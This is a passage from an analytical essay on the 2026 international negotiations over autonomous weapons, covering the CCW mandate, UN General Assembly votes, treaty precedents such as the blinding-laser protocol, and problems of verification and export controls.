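States have therefore promised to attend, work on a text and discuss its status, without committing to finish it, make it binding or include any particular ban. A single government can block agreement in the expert group, and again when the parties meet in 2028.

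Thöni called the result a significant achievement and told reporters that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". He expected the coming work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. This is a reasonable reading of the mandate, but a government that disagrees can point out that the prohibitions were dropped from the draft.

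The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also spoke of a significant achievement, but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks. The ICRC renewed its call for binding rules, though 日本時事新聞 notes that it also considered the number of states that had supported negotiations a strong signal.

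The critics are right that nothing in the decision obliges a reluctant state to accept a treaty, but they overstate the result when they treat it as a complete victory for the treaty's opponents. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but the United States had asked for an expressly non-binding document and three years to draft its first version, and it got neither. The new mandate also covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only its "elements". That is progress, but it is slow given that two armies have reportedly tested such a weapon in combat.

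A protocol would be slower than the "urgent prohibition" Türk asked for. Even if the parties adopted one in November 2028, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had consented to it. The protocol on blinding lasers took two years and nine months to enter into force after its adoption. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect in August 2031.

### The votes in New York

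No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes again, usually in December, and the vote totals change slightly with attendance.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
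| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The most important change is that the United States has voted against the resolutions under President Trump. It voted for them in 2023 and 2024 under President Biden, although it opposed a treaty. On 29 October 2026, the five votes against came from the United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Israel had abstained in 2023 and 2024. India voted against the resolution in 2023 but not in 2026, when China abstained.

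Support rose by seven votes between 2025 and 2026, but eight more states took part, so better attendance may explain the whole increase. More significantly, support has held while the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly affirmed that existing law applies and requested a report on states' views. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations, held in New York in May 2025. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations.

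The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft resolution for that year's vote, had 21 sponsors. A year later, six of them were among the seven governments that proposed the one-year negotiation in Geneva. These states can evidently win General Assembly votes, but they cannot turn those votes into law in the CCW. Voting for a resolution also does not commit a government to signing a treaty. The 2026 resolution appealed to the CCW's parties, so it would be wrong to count all 163 as supporters of negotiations anywhere else.

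### Routes to a treaty

A CCW protocol has the best chance of including the states that build these weapons. In a 2024 paper, the US government praised the CCW's expert group because its delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. Japan has argued that rules can be effective only if they are agreed by consensus, with all the states that have advanced technology taking part.

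One weakness of this argument is that consensus lets the most reluctant states block any rules at all. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, says that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This claim leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but the parties have not restricted another type of weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) reports that the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair their 2025 annual meeting, which then lasted half an hour.

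The convention contains a little-used way around part of this problem. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties. It reported in August that 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, which on paper is enough to call a conference.

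However, some of the 66 may be ready to negotiate only if everyone else is. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely argue that this restores its veto. The majority could dispute that, but its treaty would then begin with a legal fight over whether it was valid.

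Supporters of a ban on landmines pursued a separate treaty after the CCW produced only modest restrictions in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to write it, and they finished in under a year. When the CCW failed to act on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway began a similar process in 2007 that led to a ban the following year. In both cases, committed states set the aim at the outset and did not let opponents stop them.

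The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions, but the bans have still influenced some outsiders. For decades after 1991, the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines, and the last American maker of cluster munitions stopped producing them in 2016. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed.

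The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this approach. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions and mines. Ukraine has decided to leave the landmine treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced withdrawals in 2025 because they feared Russia. Governments kept to the ban while they felt safe but reconsidered it when a neighbour that had never joined became a threat, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem from the start.

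The UN General Assembly can convene a negotiating conference and let it decide by vote. This would bring in the 66 UN members that the Future of Life Institute (2024) counted outside the CCW. The resulting treaty would also have more authority than one organised by a single government and its partners.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is the most encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, so its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017 at a conference the Assembly convened, is a discouraging precedent because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

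If the expert group produces a good text by 2028 and one or two states block it, supporters can take it to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. But if they spent two years weakening the text to satisfy Russia, they would have little worth taking there. They therefore need to decide early which provisions they will not give up.

### The ban on blinding lasers

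In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that the risks of autonomous weapons would be far harder to contain once they were widely deployed. Its precedent for acting early is the 1995 CCW protocol banning blinding lasers, which now has 111 parties, including the United States and Russia. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale.

The protocol banned weapons that already existed. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production when the Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995, the month in which states adopted the protocol. A Chinese company had already offered a blinding laser for sale. States can therefore use the CCW to stop a working weapon if they act before their militaries come to depend on it.

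The protocol's narrow scope might also be a useful model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident. A ban on weapons that select people as targets could still allow anti-missile guns.

The comparison with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers fails in several important ways. Armies gave up very little by accepting that ban, because a soldier who can blind an enemy can usually shoot him. Autonomous target selection lets armies attack despite jamming and use more drones than they have pilots for, and no other weapon gives them quite the same advantages. The great powers were also on much better terms in 1995, and the United States had changed its position on blinding lasers before the final vote.

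The injuries also differ. A burned retina points to a laser, and many such injuries in one unit would point to a weapon designed to cause them. Autonomous and piloted drones cause the same wounds. Finally, states have probably lost the chance to act before any use, though the ICRC's argument still applies to wide deployment, which has not happened yet.

The Future of Life Institute answers pessimists by pointing out that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. Rivals can sign treaties, but the Biological Weapons Convention also shows the danger of signing one without a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme until about 1991.

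### Checking what a drone can do

Arms control is easiest when the banned weapon is large, rare and hard to disguise, like the missiles in silos that American and Russian inspectors could count. Autonomous drones are harder to regulate because Ukraine alone builds small attack drones by the million, and software determines whether a drone is autonomous.

Inspectors at a factory that makes the Molniya drone would find an airframe, a camera, explosives and a small computer. The same parts could be used to follow terrain, lock on to a target in the last stage of flight, or select a target. To tell which of these the drone does, the inspectors would have to read its code and the list of objects it recognises. They would also need to be sure that the drones on the front line carried the same version, because a technician could load another one in minutes after the inspection.

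An army at war is unlikely to show its code to foreigners, because an enemy that learned what the software looks for could disguise its trucks. Inspection before use is therefore almost hopeless for small drones, though it may be workable in peacetime for a few big systems, such as a ship's guns.

Investigation after an attack is more promising. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators reportedly learned a lot from a computer that Russia had failed to encrypt. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to record the area, time limit and target types its crew had set, and who had approved them. The expert group's July draft required weapons to be traceable, but the September text does not.

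Such records would work best in armies that intend to obey the treaty, where they would help the government discipline its officers and answer false accusations. A government that meant to cheat could leave out the recorder or forge its data, and a drone that explodes destroys much of the evidence anyway.

Rules about where weapons may be used would be easier to enforce than rules about what they may target. If a treaty forbade armies to send into a city any weapon that can select its own targets, investigators in Zaporizhzhia would only need to prove that a weapon had this capability, and its code is fairly good evidence of that. But outsiders would still have to trust whoever held the wreckage, so a treaty would need to give independent experts the right to examine the wreckage.

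Governments have not always accepted the findings of the Chemical Weapons Convention's experts. Verification alone rarely compels a government to comply, but it gives other governments a reason to impose sanctions and makes denial less believable. That may be the most a treaty on autonomous weapons can achieve.

### Controls on computers and finished weapons

If inspectors cannot find the software, governments could try to cut off the supply of hardware, such as the Nvidia modules that Russia apparently obtains through resellers.

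Making the computer modules more expensive would achieve little. If controls tripled the price from, say, $300 to $900, equipping 10,000 drones would cost an extra $6 million, a small sum for a country fighting a war of this size. Limiting the supply would hurt more. An army that loses a module with every drone needs a steady flow of thousands, far more than the 50 a smuggler can carry in a suitcase. Orders of that size come from repeat customers and leave invoices and shipping records. Governments could require distributors to identify the final buyer of any bulk order and could punish those that don't.

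Russia would look for substitutes, such as Chinese modules or the processors in ordinary phones. Developers can also shrink recognition software to run on weaker hardware, with some loss of accuracy. A drone with a weaker computer might be less effective against Ukraine's army and more dangerous to civilians, because it would misidentify more objects.

Export controls of this kind also cannot single out autonomous weapons, because the same module can steer a warehouse robot or help a cruise missile navigate. This is not a problem for governments that want to weaken Russia's arms industry, since they want to stop the missile too. But export controls are a crude way to enforce a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, and they would need the cooperation of China, which makes many of the possible substitutes.

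Controls on finished weapons look more useful. Governments already license arms exports, and a ban on transfers, like the one in the laser protocol, would make it harder for armed groups and poorer armies to buy a tested system with software, training and spare parts. It would not stop anyone from copying the software, but most groups able to do that could not build a reliable weapon around it.

### A treaty without the main producers

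Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the State Department feared a treaty would mainly hold back the countries that obeyed it. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that Japan would take on obligations while Russia, North Korea and perhaps China would not.

Some of the treaty's members would have arms industries. Reaching Critical Will lists France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Pakistan among the supporters of the 2025 joint statement in favour of negotiating. If these governments joined a treaty, their manufacturers would have to design weapons with limits on time, area and targets. Foreign customers might then get weapons with the same limits, because a company would rather build one version than two.

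The treaty could also affect American forces indirectly. NATO members that joined would have to decide whether their officers could plan attacks using an ally's banned weapons, and whether that ally could store them on their territory. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to fight alongside countries that have not joined, and European governments would almost certainly insist on a similar clause. Even so, the Pentagon would have a practical reason to avoid weapons its allies could not use.

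Russia has fewer allies of that kind and less reason to care about its reputation. A treaty might eventually influence it through customary law, which can bind states that never signed, but a state that objects from the beginning can usually claim to be exempt. In the short term, the treaty would affect Russia through sanctions and its members' refusal to sell Russia parts, and governments can do both without a treaty.

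The legal form matters most to Russia's neighbours. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a party must follow a protocol's rules against an enemy only if that enemy is also bound by the protocol, or accepts and applies it. Poland or Ukraine could therefore join a CCW protocol and still be free under it to use the restricted weapons against Russia if Russia stayed out, though general humanitarian law would still apply. The landmine treaty has no such exception, because its members promise never to use the mines under any circumstances. A protocol would be safer for these countries to join than a treaty like that, but it would protect far fewer people in the war in Ukraine, where the weapons are being tested.
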